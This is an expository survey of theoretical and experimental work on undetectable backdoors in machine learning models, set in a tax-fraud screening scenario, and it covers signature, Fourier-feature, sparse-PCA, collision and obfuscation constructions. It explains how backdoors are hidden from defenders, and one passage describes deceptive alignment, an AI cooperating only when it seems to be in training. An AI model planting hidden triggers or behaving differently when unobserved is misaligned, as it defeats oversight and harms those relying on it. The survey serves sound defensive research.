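# Backdoor defense games and the removal of hidden behaviors without detecting them

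## What is a backdoor defense game?

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a modification that makes the model behave differently on certain rare inputs and almost identically everywhere else. The trigger is the input that activates the backdoor, or a pattern that does so when added to an input. For years researchers studied backdoors mostly by experiment. One group would publish a way to plant them, another would publish a way to find them, and a new attack would soon get past that defense. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) attributed this cycle to a lack of formal definitions and proofs, and supplied some. Such work treats the problem as a mathematical game in which an attacker supplies a model that may contain a backdoor and a defender has to use the model safely. A theorem then establishes which player can win, whatever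 strategy the other uses.

### The tax office and its contractor

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger with an imaginary contract. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wants a model to screen tax filings. Human auditors will examine only the filings that the model flags as possible fraud. The IRS lacks the expertise to train such a model, so it hires a company named Eve, which delivers one that correctly classifies 90% of randomly sampled filings.

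Eve has also hidden a backdoor in it. The backdoor might be a secret whitelist of people whose filings always pass, perhaps with a blacklist of people whom the model sends to audit. Or it might be a secret perturbation, where every possible filing can be cleared by some tiny change, such as writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". Finding the right change takes a key that only Eve holds, and she can sell these changes to tax evaders.

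The IRS can easily verify the 90% figure, but it is an average, and good average accuracy is compatible with a wrong answer on any particular input that an adversary cares about (Vafa, 2026, *Backdoors in ML*, lecture at MIT). A model with 90% accuracy gets one filing in ten wrong. In an honest training run, nobody chooses which filings those are, but Eve can choose some of them.

Suppose that one filing in a billion contains a trigger. A tester who draws a million random filings has a $1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^6}$ chance, or about 0.1%, of finding at least one trigger. For a 50% chance, the tester would need about 693 million filings. Measuring accuracy would not reveal Eve's backdoor either, because the backdoor shifts accuracy by at most one part in a billion, while the sampling error of an estimate from a million filings is about 0.03 percentage points, some 300,000 times larger.

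Even a sample that contains a trigger may not reveal the backdoor. If the whitelist covers 100 people out of 100 million, a random sample of a million filings will contain about one of theirs. But the model gets about 100,000 of those filings wrong for ordinary reasons, so one more wrongly approved filing looks like any other mistake.

Triggers can be rare even when every filing has one nearby. If a taxpayer makes 30 harmless yes-or-no choices in filling out the form (abbreviate the street or not, round a deduction or not), there are $2^{30}$, or about 1.07 billion, versions of the same filing. If exactly one version activates the backdoor, and honest taxpayers make these choices more or less at random, then triggers make up roughly a billionth of all filings, even though any tax evader's filing could be turned into one by changing these choices.

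### The moves of the game

A mathematical version of this story must specify who chooses the task (the distribution of inputs and their correct answers), who chooses the trigger, how the attacker may alter the model, what the defender gets to see, and what counts as winning. The table shows three sets of rules covering everything except the winning condition. The rules for model-level detection come from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, and those for mitigation come from Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues. The rules for input-level detection come from Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety.

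| Defender's goal | Who chooses the task | Who chooses the trigger | Limit on the attacker's model | What the defender sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level detection | The client, who also names a training algorithm | The attacker, by slightly changing an input | It must pass for a product of the named algorithm | The model, through queries or in full |
| Input-level detection | The attacker | Chance | It may differ from the clean model on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, and must differ on the trigger | The full model, one input, and random examples with the model's answers |
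| Mitigation | Nature | The attacker | Its average error against the true answers is at most $\varepsilon_0$ | Answers to queries, and in some versions random examples with true answers |

In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the trigger is chosen at random because an attacker who could choose it could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. Games also differ in how they limit the attacker's model. If the limit compares the model with the truth, as it does for mitigation, Eve can use the whole 10% of errors for her backdoor. If it compares the altered model with a clean one, she must start from an honest model and may change only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its answers, which could be as little as one in a billion.

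The order of play also matters. In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker knows the detection strategy in advance, so a winning strategy has to work against every attack. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) raises this point for a related game, in which the defender trains the model and the attacker only sends inputs. If no single attack beats every defender, then each attack fails against at least one defender, but that defender may differ from attack to attack. The IRS has to choose its defense before it knows which attack is coming, so it needs one that withstands them all.

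### Three things a defender might want

Model-level detection means deciding whether a given model contains a backdoor without having a suspicious input to examine. The IRS would have Eve's file and would have to decide whether it contains a whitelist or a secret perturbation. A test that always answers "backdoored" catches every backdoored model but is useless, so the definition uses the test's advantage, which is the difference between how often it flags backdoored models and how often it flags honestly trained ones. The defender wins if the advantage is more than negligible.

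Input-level detection happens when the model is in use. After the model approves a filing, the IRS must decide whether that filing is a trigger, but it doesn't have to find anyone else on the whitelist. In the formal game, the defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with its trigger, each with probability one half. The defender wins by accepting in the clean case and rejecting in the backdoored one, so blind guessing wins half the time. A strategy that wins 99% of the time wrongly flags at most 2% of inputs in the clean rounds, since those are half of all rounds. The IRS could probably tolerate that error rate, because a human auditor would review each flagged filing.

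Mitigation means using a suspect model to produce safe answers or a safe model, whether or not the suspect model has a backdoor. A defense is oblivious if the defender doesn't try to find out whether or where a backdoor exists. The IRS would run Eve's model inside its own procedure and use only the procedure's output. A global mitigator outputs a new model, while a local mitigator produces a safe answer for a single filing.

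Because the IRS doesn't know the right answers, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a "safe" answer by comparison with a canonical model. This is a clean model, or a distribution over clean models, that the defender specifies without reference to anything Eve supplied. It could be whatever model the IRS would have got by training honestly in-house. The mitigator wins if, for every suspect model with average error at most $\varepsilon_0$, its output is nearly indistinguishable from the canonical model and has average error at most some $\varepsilon_1$. Eve's choices then have almost no influence on what the IRS ends up using, although the canonical model may still be wrong about a given taxpayer for reasons unrelated to Eve.

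The accuracy requirement rules out trivial defenses such as marking every filing as fraud, which is immune to Eve but useless. Mitigation must also be efficient, because an agency with enough labeled filings could always discard Eve's model and train its own. It is worth having only if it takes far fewer resources than that. The IRS can check the condition on $\varepsilon_0$ itself by measuring the error of Eve's model. This takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon_0^2$ random labeled filings, or on the order of a hundred when $\varepsilon_0$ is 10%.

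### Tools from cryptography and learning theory

The difficulty of defending against a backdoor depends first on the defender's access to the model. A defender with black-box access can only query the model, by entering a filing and reading the answer. A defender with white-box access can read the model's full description, including its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. If Eve had stored her whitelist as a plain list of names, a white-box defender could read it, while a black-box defender would have to guess the names one by one.

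It also depends on computing power. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size $n$. At $n = 100$, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps needs a million, and one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$. A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as $n$ grows. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible, but $1/n^{10}$ is not.

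Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time test has only a negligible advantage in telling a sample of one from a sample of the other. A backdoor is computationally undetectable when the distributions of backdoored and clean models are computationally indistinguishable. Statistical closeness is a stronger condition because it applies to every test, however much computing power the test uses. Total variation distance measures this closeness as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the distance is 0.1, and the best possible guess about which coin produced a single toss is right 55% of the time. A backdoor is statistically undetectable when the distance between the distributions of backdoored and clean models is close to zero.

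Most cryptography relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, since recovering the primes from the product seems to be very hard. Cryptographers assume that one-way functions exist but have not proved it, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Under this assumption, they can build two further tools that are important for backdoors.

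In a digital signature scheme, the owner has a private key for signing messages, and everyone else has a public key for checking the signatures. Nobody without the private key can efficiently produce a valid new signature, even after seeing signatures on messages of their own choosing. This helps Eve because a model that contains only the public key can recognize inputs she has signed, but someone who reads every weight in the model still cannot sign an input.

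A pseudorandom function is a function with a secret key whose outputs no efficient observer can tell from coin flips. It also shows that the computational and statistical notions can differ greatly. Suppose the key has 100 bits and a defender sees the function's yes-or-no answers on 200 inputs. With unlimited time, the defender could try all $2^{100}$ keys to see whether one fits. A truly random function would match some key with probability at most $2^{100}/2^{200} = 2^{-100}$, so this test is almost never wrong. But it is far too slow to run, and if the function is secure, no fast test does appreciably better than guessing.

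Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a concept from learning theory. A learner receives random inputs and the outputs of an unknown function from a known class. It must, with high probability, output a hypothesis that disagrees with the function on at most a small fraction of inputs. Efficient PAC learning requires the learner to do this in polynomial time for every function in the class and every distribution of inputs.

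The number of examples it needs depends on the VC dimension of the class (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues use a small class in which each function outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, like a whitelist with a single name. This class can label any one input $a$ both ways, since the function for $a$ outputs 1 and any other function outputs 0. For two inputs, $a$ and $b$, it can produce the labels (1,0), (0,1) and, with the function for some third input, (0,0), but (1,1) would need a function that outputs 1 on two inputs. The VC dimension is therefore 1, however many functions the class contains. By the same reasoning, whitelists of up to 100 names have VC dimension 100, since they can label any 100 people in every possible way but cannot label 101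 people all 1.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, recalls the standard result that to reach error $\varepsilon$ on a class of VC dimension $d$, a learner needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ examples in the worst case, and that this many suffice up to a logarithmic factor. For the 100-name whitelists and an error of 1%, this is roughly 10,000 examples. These bounds do not cover running time. A family of pseudorandom functions with 100-bit keys contains at most $2^{100}$ functions, and labeling $d$ inputs in every possible way requires at least $2^d$ functions, so the family's VC dimension is also at most 100. About 10,000 examples would again be enough to determine the function, but no efficient algorithm can learn it. A defender in a backdoor defense game may therefore have enough information to learn a function but not enough time to do so.

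### Built models and trained models

The most discouraging theorems in the field are about models that an adversary built. In the work of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, the attacker either adds a signature check to a finished model or tampers with the random numbers used in training. In the main impossibility result of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker writes the altered function directly, as a program scrambled to hide how it works. Eve could do any of this, because the IRS receives only a finished file from her.

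Many backdoors that worry people in practice arise instead when someone adds bad examples to the training data and the model learns the backdoor through ordinary training. Kaneko lists the channels through which information about a trigger can enter a model, including the training labels, the randomness of training and the weights themselves. Kaneko proves that an attacker who can use only the labels cannot hide the trigger rule cryptographically. If a model can learn the rule from labeled examples in training, a defender with white-box access and equally many such examples can learn it too. This result helps defenders less than it may seem to, because few of them start with labeled triggers. It also concerns reconstructing the rule, which is a different task from any of the three goals above.

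There may also be no attacker. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when subtle cues suggest it is in training and to stop cooperating when those cues are missing. The trained system corresponds to the backdoored function, and inputs without the cues correspond to the triggers. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because nobody draws the trigger at random and the bad behavior has to arise from the architecture and the training data. The defender may also have the full training record, unlike the IRS, which never gets one from Eve.

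The impossibility results may not all apply to a model produced by training. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their scrambled program. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, too tangled for anyone to read. Theorems about deliberately built programs don't settle how well that would protect a backdoor.

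## Can a backdoored model be made indistinguishable from a clean one?

Some kinds of backdoored model can be made indistinguishable from clean ones if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to add a signature check to any trained classifier so that nobody can discover the change through queries. They also showed how to hide a secret in the random weights of a simple network so that even a defender who reads every weight will miss it. In 2026 other researchers extended this work to deep networks and to the kind of image classifier that people download. Some of those later results depend heavily on which models count as clean.

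### A signature check beside the classifier

The signature backdoor treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature on it. A checking routine, which contains only the public key, runs alongside the original classifier and overrides its answer whenever the signature is valid. In the tax example, the signature could be in unimportant details, such as the cents in each deduction. Ordinary filings contain no valid signature, so they get the original model's answer.

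A defender with black-box access can notice the backdoor only by finding an input on which the two models differ. Any such input contains a valid signature, so finding one efficiently would mean forging a signature. The guarantee therefore requires only that one-way functions exist, a minimal assumption by cryptographic standards. The backdoored model must also be practically as accurate as the original, since otherwise random testing would find inputs where they differ. Even someone who has seen many triggers can't make a new one, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

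The theorem does not protect the backdoor from a defender who reads the weights, because the checking routine is visible in them. But further training may not remove the backdoor. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight in whichever direction reduces the model's error. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes it. The rewritten network is about the same size, with one extra layer, and is so redundant that altering any single weight doesn't change its output. However, anyone who tried to train the network would find it odd that its weights never changed.

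### Secrets in random weights

To fool a white-box defender, the attacker needs a model in which random-looking weights are normal. Random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007, produces such models. It multiplies the input $x$ by $m$ random vectors $g_i$, takes a cosine of each result, and trains only the weights $w_i$ that combine the cosines:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

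An honest trainer draws each $g_i$ from a standard Gaussian distribution. The attacker draws them from a distribution that looks Gaussian but bunches the vectors into evenly spaced layers along one secret direction, then runs the rest of the algorithm faithfully on the client's data. Cryptographers call these layers Gaussian pancakes. Because of the even spacing, adding the key to any input shifts every $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ by almost exactly a whole number plus one half. A cosine shifted by half a period changes sign, so a feature with the value $\cos(2\pi\cdot 0.1)=0.81$ becomes $\cos(2\pi\cdot 0.6)=-0.81$. Every feature changes sign, so their weighted sum does too, whatever the trained weights are.

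Undetectability depends on the assumed hardness of continuous learning with errors. A solver receives pairs $(y,z)$, where $y$ is a Gaussian vector and $z$ is a number between 0 and 1. Either every $z$ is uniformly random, or every $z$ is the fractional part of $\gamma\langle y,s\rangle+e$, where $s$ is a secret vector, $\gamma$ is a scaling factor and $e$ is a little noise. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell which. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang supported it in 2021 by proving that an efficient solver would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Later work gave a reduction that does not need a quantum computer. These reductions apply even to the hardest lattices, so an efficient algorithm for random instances of the learning problem would break lattice problems that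 much of post-quantum cryptography relies on.

A similar construction uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The attacker draws the weight vectors from a Gaussian whose variance is $1+\theta$ instead of 1 along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. Pushing an input along that direction raises the activations enough to change the output.

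Detecting the extra variance is the sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) problem. Given random vectors in $d$ dimensions, the solver must decide whether they come from $\mathcal N(0,I)$ or from $\mathcal N(0,I+\theta vv^\top)$, where $v$ is an unknown unit vector with only $k$ nonzero entries. A solver with unlimited time could check every set of $k$ coordinates, but for $d=1{,}000$ and $k=30$ there are about $10^{57}$ such sets. Theorists believe no efficient method works when $k$ is at most about $\sqrt d$ and $\theta$ is small enough.

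The evidence comes from the planted clique problem. In a graph of $n$ points, a coin flip decides whether each pair is connected, but someone may also have secretly connected every pair within some set of points. In a graph of 10,000 points, chance alone produces fully connected sets of around 20 points, so a set of 50 would be conclusive evidence of tampering. But nobody knows an efficient way to detect a hidden set much smaller than $\sqrt n$, which is 100 here. The assumption that no efficient way exists is a weaker foundation than the lattice problems, because it is a conjecture about random instances that no worst-case result supports. The guarantee is also weaker, because the best efficient test's advantage tends to zero as the network grows but need not be cryptographically negligible.

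Both constructions have consequences for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. The Fourier-feature theorem holds for any method of training the output weights, including methods designed to resist such alterations. An attacker could therefore deliver a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one. Proof that the attacker ran the right algorithm on the right data would not help unless it also showed that the random numbers were generated properly.

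The theorems apply only to networks with one hidden layer of random weights that training never changes. Most networks begin with random weights and then update all of them, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether these backdoors could remain after such training. Anyone who sees an input before and after Eve alters it can also recover the Fourier-feature key by subtracting one from the other.

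The 2022 work also did not establish that the key gives Eve a power that others lack. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with showing that, in the Fourier-feature construction, someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Goldwasser and colleagues had contrasted the key's small changes, of size about $d^{\varepsilon}$ for any chosen $\varepsilon>0$, with the changes of about $\sqrt d$ that naturally occurring adversarial examples need. For $d=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=1/4$, that is 10 against 100. The later finding suggests that outsiders can do much better than $\sqrt d$ against these networks. The backdoor is still undetectable, but the key would have little value to a buyer.

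### The Fourier-feature backdoor in code

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the construction with ordinary numerical Python libraries in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (September 2026). Their main model had 64 input coordinates, 1,200 random features and a key that changed 10 of those coordinates. It classified 68.8% of clean inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. The key flipped 86.9% of predictions, while a random fake key flipped 48.9%, which is about chance. According to the theorem, the key should flip almost every prediction, and they traced the shortfall to a constant whose value the proof does not specify. Increasing it raised the flip rate to between 99.8% and 99.9%.

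They then ran six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the model's outputs, and none found a significant difference from a clean model. To check the tests' sensitivity, they also compared two clean models with each other and again found no difference. That comparison only shows that the tests don't raise false alarms. To show that the tests can catch a backdoor, they would have to run them on a model with a known irregularity and detect it. None of the six tests checks for evenly spaced layers along an unknown direction.

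Collins and colleagues warn against treating these results as evidence of security. They tried models with up to 128 inputs and keys with up to 40 coordinates, sizes they chose for convenience. The lattice reductions imply hardness only as the dimensions grow, just as factoring is hard in general but easy for small numbers. The experiment shows that the mechanism works without specialized software, but not that a determined analyst would fail to find a key of this size. They also point out that Eve adds the same key every time, so a client who logged inputs might notice the same offset recurring in unrelated ones.

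### Hidden from defenders with unlimited computing power

The Fourier-feature and ReLU guarantees hold only against efficient defenders. Bogdanov and colleagues prove something stronger for a class of deep networks, in which backdoored and honest models have nearly the same distribution. The networks must meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input, a list of $n$ numbers, by an $m\times n$ matrix of independent Gaussian entries. Here $m$ is much smaller than $n$, and training never changes the matrix.
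- The remaining layers together are bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they stretch or shrink the distance between two points only within fixed limits.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Each condition has precedents in machine learning. Random matrices of this kind roughly preserve distances while mapping data to fewer dimensions, and researchers often limit how much a network can stretch distances to make it more robust. But the second condition also rules out compression after the first layer, which excludes most ordinary classifiers because they end by reducing each input to a few class scores.

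Unlike the earlier backdoors, this one also lets the attacker change the input while barely changing the output. The attacker holds a vector $z$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, and for every input $x$, the model gives almost the same output on $x$ and $x+z$. Bogdanov and colleagues call two such inputs a colliding pair. The outputs are close because the first-layer matrix $A$ sends $z$ almost to zero, so $A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax$, and the later layers cannot magnify the difference by much. An attacker could use collisions to make a sensitive system miss an item or mistake it for another.

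They measure the backdoor's strength by comparing two output distances. One is the smallest that an efficient outsider can achieve between two different inputs, and the other is the largest that the key ever leaves between $x$ and $x+z$. Strength is the first divided by the second, so the key is useful if the ratio exceeds 1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their theorem guarantees

$$\text{total variation distance}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac mn},\qquad \text{strength}\gtrsim\frac{2^{n/m}}{\beta\sqrt{nm}},$$

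where $\beta$ measures how much the later layers distort distances. More compression makes the backdoor both stronger and harder to detect. If $n=10{,}000$ and $m=100$, the distance is about 0.1. The strength is about $10^{30}/1{,}000$, or $10^{27}$, before dividing by $\beta$.

The proof depends on how many sign vectors a matrix sends almost to zero. The attacker effectively chooses $z$ first and then a matrix that sends it almost to zero, so a matrix that does this to many sign vectors is more likely to be chosen. Suppose that half of all honest matrices sent 9 sign vectors almost to zero and the other half sent 11. The attacker would then choose from the first half 45% of the time and from the second half 55% of the time, and the total variation distance from honest sampling would be 0.05. Most of the proof shows that the number of such vectors varies little between matrices when $m$ is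 much smaller than $n$.

Honestly trained models contain collisions too. Every backdoored matrix has one, so if the distance between the distributions is 0.1, at least 90% of honest matrices must also have one. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody can find these collisions efficiently. Proving that a model contains a collision would therefore be almost no evidence that Eve tampered with it. The difference is that Eve knows where the collision in her model is, and she could even use that knowledge to prove that she trained it.

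The bound on the distance is nearly the best possible, because a simple test comes close to it. In the example above, the squares of the first-layer weights add up to about 1,000,000 in an honest model, with a standard deviation of about 1,400, and to about 100 less in a backdoored one. A test based on this sum has an advantage of roughly 0.03, which is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Someone who collected 2,000 independently backdoored models from Eve could detect the shift at about three standard deviations.

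An outsider with unlimited computing power could still find a collision by exhaustive search, so the value of the key depends on a computational assumption. Because the bi-Lipschitz condition prevents the later layers from squashing distances, any collision in the whole network must already be a collision in the first layer. Earlier work had shown that an efficient way of finding first-layer collisions would solve worst-case lattice problems.

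### What the collision experiments tested

Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grayscale pictures of clothing. They trained a network with a fixed $256\times784$ first layer to produce embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the pictures. A linear classifier using these embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Accuracy fell to about 86.5% when they compressed the range of pixel values to make room for the backdoor's changes. When they added a scaled-up $z$ to a picture of an ankle boot, the new embedding was much closer to the original embedding than that of another random ankle boot was.

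The theorem guarantees little for a network of this size. Since $n/m$ is about 3.1, $2^{n/m}$ is about 8, and dividing by $\sqrt{nm}\approx448$ gives a strength far below 1. The estimated total variation distance is about 0.57, which would allow fairly reliable detection. These figures ignore constants, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave a precise estimate to future work. The demonstration shows that a network meeting the three conditions can learn something useful and carry a collision key, but the key's secrecy is unproven.

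In a separate experiment, they tested whether four search algorithms could match a planted collision in a single layer. LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, can recover a planted vector if the collision is extremely close, but in tests with up to 50 inputs it failed once they made the collision somewhat looser. They ran the other three on layers with 100 inputs. One picks the shortest column of the matrix, and the other two come from earlier research on this problem.

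| Outputs of the layer ($m$) | Length of $Az$ for the planted vector | Best length that the three algorithms found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.03 |
| 20 | $2.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.09 |
| 30 | $3.3\times10^{-10}$ | 0.13 |

The planted vector did better by a factor of hundreds of millions. But for $m=10$, $2^{n/m}$ is only 1,024, so the experimenters planted a far closer collision than the theorem's statistical guarantee covers. The expected number of collisions that close in a clean $10\times100$ matrix is below $10^{-60}$, so a defender with unlimited time could expose the backdoor by searching all $2^{100}$ sign vectors. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient defenders would still see no difference, which would be a computational guarantee, but they have not proved it.

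### Backdoors in pretrained image classifiers

Most models that people download have been trained in every layer, and nobody can write down the distribution of trained weights, so it is hard to say what a backdoored model should be indistinguishable from. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by constructing a clean distribution, which comes from taking a trained classifier and adding random Gaussian noise to some weights in its final, fully connected layers. The paper's attack, Sparse Backdoor, adds the same kind of noise plus a faint signal along secret sparse directions. Subtracting the original weights leaves exactly the sparse PCA problem, so telling the backdoored model from the noisy clean one is at least as hard as solving sparse PCA.

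The noisy model must also behave like the original to be a good example of a clean model. Choudhary and colleagues assume that on nearly all inputs the top class outscores the runner-up by some minimum margin, and they keep the noise too small to change which class scores highest. In their experiments the original and noisy models agreed on 97.2% to 99.97% of predictions. Like the 2022 ReLU result, the theorem shows only that a detector's advantage tends to zero as the layers widen.

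Tests of the attack covered three kinds of network and three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, which contains images of everyday objects in ten classes, a small convolutional network assigned triggered images to the attacker's chosen class 99.5% of the time, compared with 93.5% for ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a vision transformer. Success rates were lower on street-number images (75.5% to 95.5%) and traffic signs (60.8% to 75.0%).

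Three published detectors that try to reconstruct a trigger from the model had a mean advantage of 0.12 in telling backdoored models from noisy clean ones. The best single result was 0.50. The mean is no better than guessing, because each comparison used only ten models of each kind and ignored the sign of the difference. Under those conditions, a detector that flagged models at random would often score between 0.1 and 0.2.

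Accuracy was more revealing. Noise alone changed it by at most 0.2 percentage points, but the full backdoor lowered it by as much as 9.1 points, from 94.3% to 85.2% for ResNet-18 on street numbers. A defender who knew what accuracy to expect could use that gap to detect the backdoor efficiently. Under the theorem, such efficient tests must fail for large enough networks with suitable settings, so the gap suggests that some of the tested models did not meet those conditions. The vision transformer on CIFAR-10 lost only 0.2 points, so this test would not work on it.

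Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, weakened the backdoor in some cases but not others. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the final layers for 20 passes over a clean dataset 1% the size of the original training set. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time against the convolutional network and the vision transformer, but its success rate against ResNet-18 fell from 93.5% to 40.3%. On traffic signs, it fell from 75.0% to 4.9% against the convolutional network. Accuracy on clean images often recovered after a single pass, so a defender could easily conclude that the model was safe while the backdoor still worked.

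The proof depends on accepting the noisy model as clean. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must pass any model that behaves cleanly. The noisy model behaves like the original, so the detector must pass it, and then it cannot reliably reject the backdoored one. This is correct if a detector must judge models by behavior alone. But a model repository could use a cruder rule and reject any classifier whose final layers seem to contain added noise. This would also reject some harmless noisy models, which would matter little if honest suppliers rarely submit them. The theorem does not exclude such a rule, because it does not compare the backdoored weights with ordinary trained ones. Choudhary and colleagues say that a detector's advantage against noisy models carries over to the originals because the two give nearly the same answers, but that doesn't follow if the detector examines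 the weights.

In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) similarly object that the noisy reference is not a naturally occurring distribution of weights. Their attack adds no noise. A network that has learned to distinguish two classes must already contain internal directions that separate them. The attack strengthens one of these directions, then searches for a trigger that pushes inputs along it. In 16 tests on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, using CIFAR-10 and three medical image datasets, its success rate ranged from 85% to 100%. Neural Cleanse, one of the detectors Choudhary and colleagues used, did not detect the attack in any of the tests.

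The same triggers often fooled the unmodified model as well. In one test on tissue images, they fooled the model 96% of the time before the backdoor was added and 100% after, so most of that attack's success came from ordinary adversarial examples. But in a test on blood cells, the backdoor raised the success rate from 0% to 89%.

Eggen and colleagues compare their backdoored model with naturally trained ones, which is the comparison a client cares about, but they can only conjecture that the two are indistinguishable. A proof would probably need a mathematical description of trained weights, which does not yet exist. Their secret direction isn't random, so the sparse PCA argument does not apply, and they acknowledge that a detector might estimate it. They also assume that the defender has no clean model for comparison and cannot train one. That assumption fits the IRS, but not a repository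 with many similar models or a company checking its own model against earlier versions.

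## Can cryptography hide a backdoor inside a transformer or a language model?

Cryptography can hide a backdoor in a language model, at least in theory. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) proves that efficient defenders cannot detect a backdoor in almost any kind of neural network, provided that honest suppliers also scramble their models before release. *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) builds a cryptographic check into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A defender may be able to find that check, but cannot efficiently find an input that passes it.

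### Networks as circuits

The scrambling method works on Boolean circuits, which use AND, OR and NOT gates to turn input bits into output bits. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore first show that a network can be converted into a circuit with nearly the same output. They scale each input number to lie between 0 and 1 and keep its first $k$ binary digits. If the network's output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input, the circuit's output is within $L/2^k$ of the network's. For $L=100$ and $k=20$, the difference is less than 0.0001. A second theorem shows how to turn circuits back into networks, so the client still receives an ordinary-looking file of weights. Both conversions run in polynomial time.

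Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) comes between the two conversions and rewrites a circuit without changing any of its outputs. If two circuits have the same size and agree on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. For example, "not both $a$ and $b$" is the same function as "not $a$, or not $b$". After obfuscation, nobody could efficiently work out which version the programmer had written.

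Cryptographers originally hoped for a method that would make reading a program no more useful than running it. Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program. The historical summary in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) describes indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) as the weaker notion that remained. Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that an efficient iO method hides at least as much as any other obfuscation would, so iO is still the best anyone can do in general.

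### Why reading the weights does not help

The 2022 signature backdoor cannot be detected by querying the model, but anyone who reads the weights can see the signature check. Obfuscation is meant to hide this check. However, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) only guarantees that two circuits are hard to tell apart if they agree on every input. A backdoored circuit and a clean one give different outputs on triggers, so the guarantee does not cover them.

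The proof gets around this by using a hypothetical third circuit. Eve's backdoor responds to a secret random string, but her circuit stores only the output of a pseudorandom generator on that string. Such a generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. The third circuit stores a truly random string instead, and no efficient defender can detect the change.

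If the secret has 128 bits and the stored value has 256, the generator has at most $2^{128}$ possible outputs among $2^{256}$ strings. A truly random string is one of those outputs with probability at most $2^{-128}$. So the third circuit almost certainly has a backdoor that no input can activate, and it then agrees with the clean circuit on every input. iO makes those two indistinguishable. The backdoored circuit is also indistinguishable from the third, so an efficient defender cannot tell it from the clean one.

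This backdoor alone would be easy to copy, because anyone who saw one trigger could reuse the secret string in other inputs. Kalavasis and colleagues add a signature check so that each trigger works for only one input. They prove that, for classifiers and any $\varepsilon>0$, suitable settings let the attacker bring the model's output to within $\varepsilon$ of a value fixed in advance, while changing each input number by at most $\varepsilon$.

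### Why honest suppliers must obfuscate too

The theorem compares a backdoored, obfuscated model with a clean, obfuscated one. It doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden if the clean models are ordinary trained networks, because a network made of obfuscated logic gates looks nothing like them. The two circuits must also be the same size, so an honest supplier would have to pad the clean circuit to match the backdoored one.

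Kalavasis and colleagues think some restriction of this kind is unavoidable, since white-box undetectable backdoors are unlikely to exist for arbitrary training procedures. For example, training without randomness has only one correct result for given data, so a client who has the data can rerun the training and compare.

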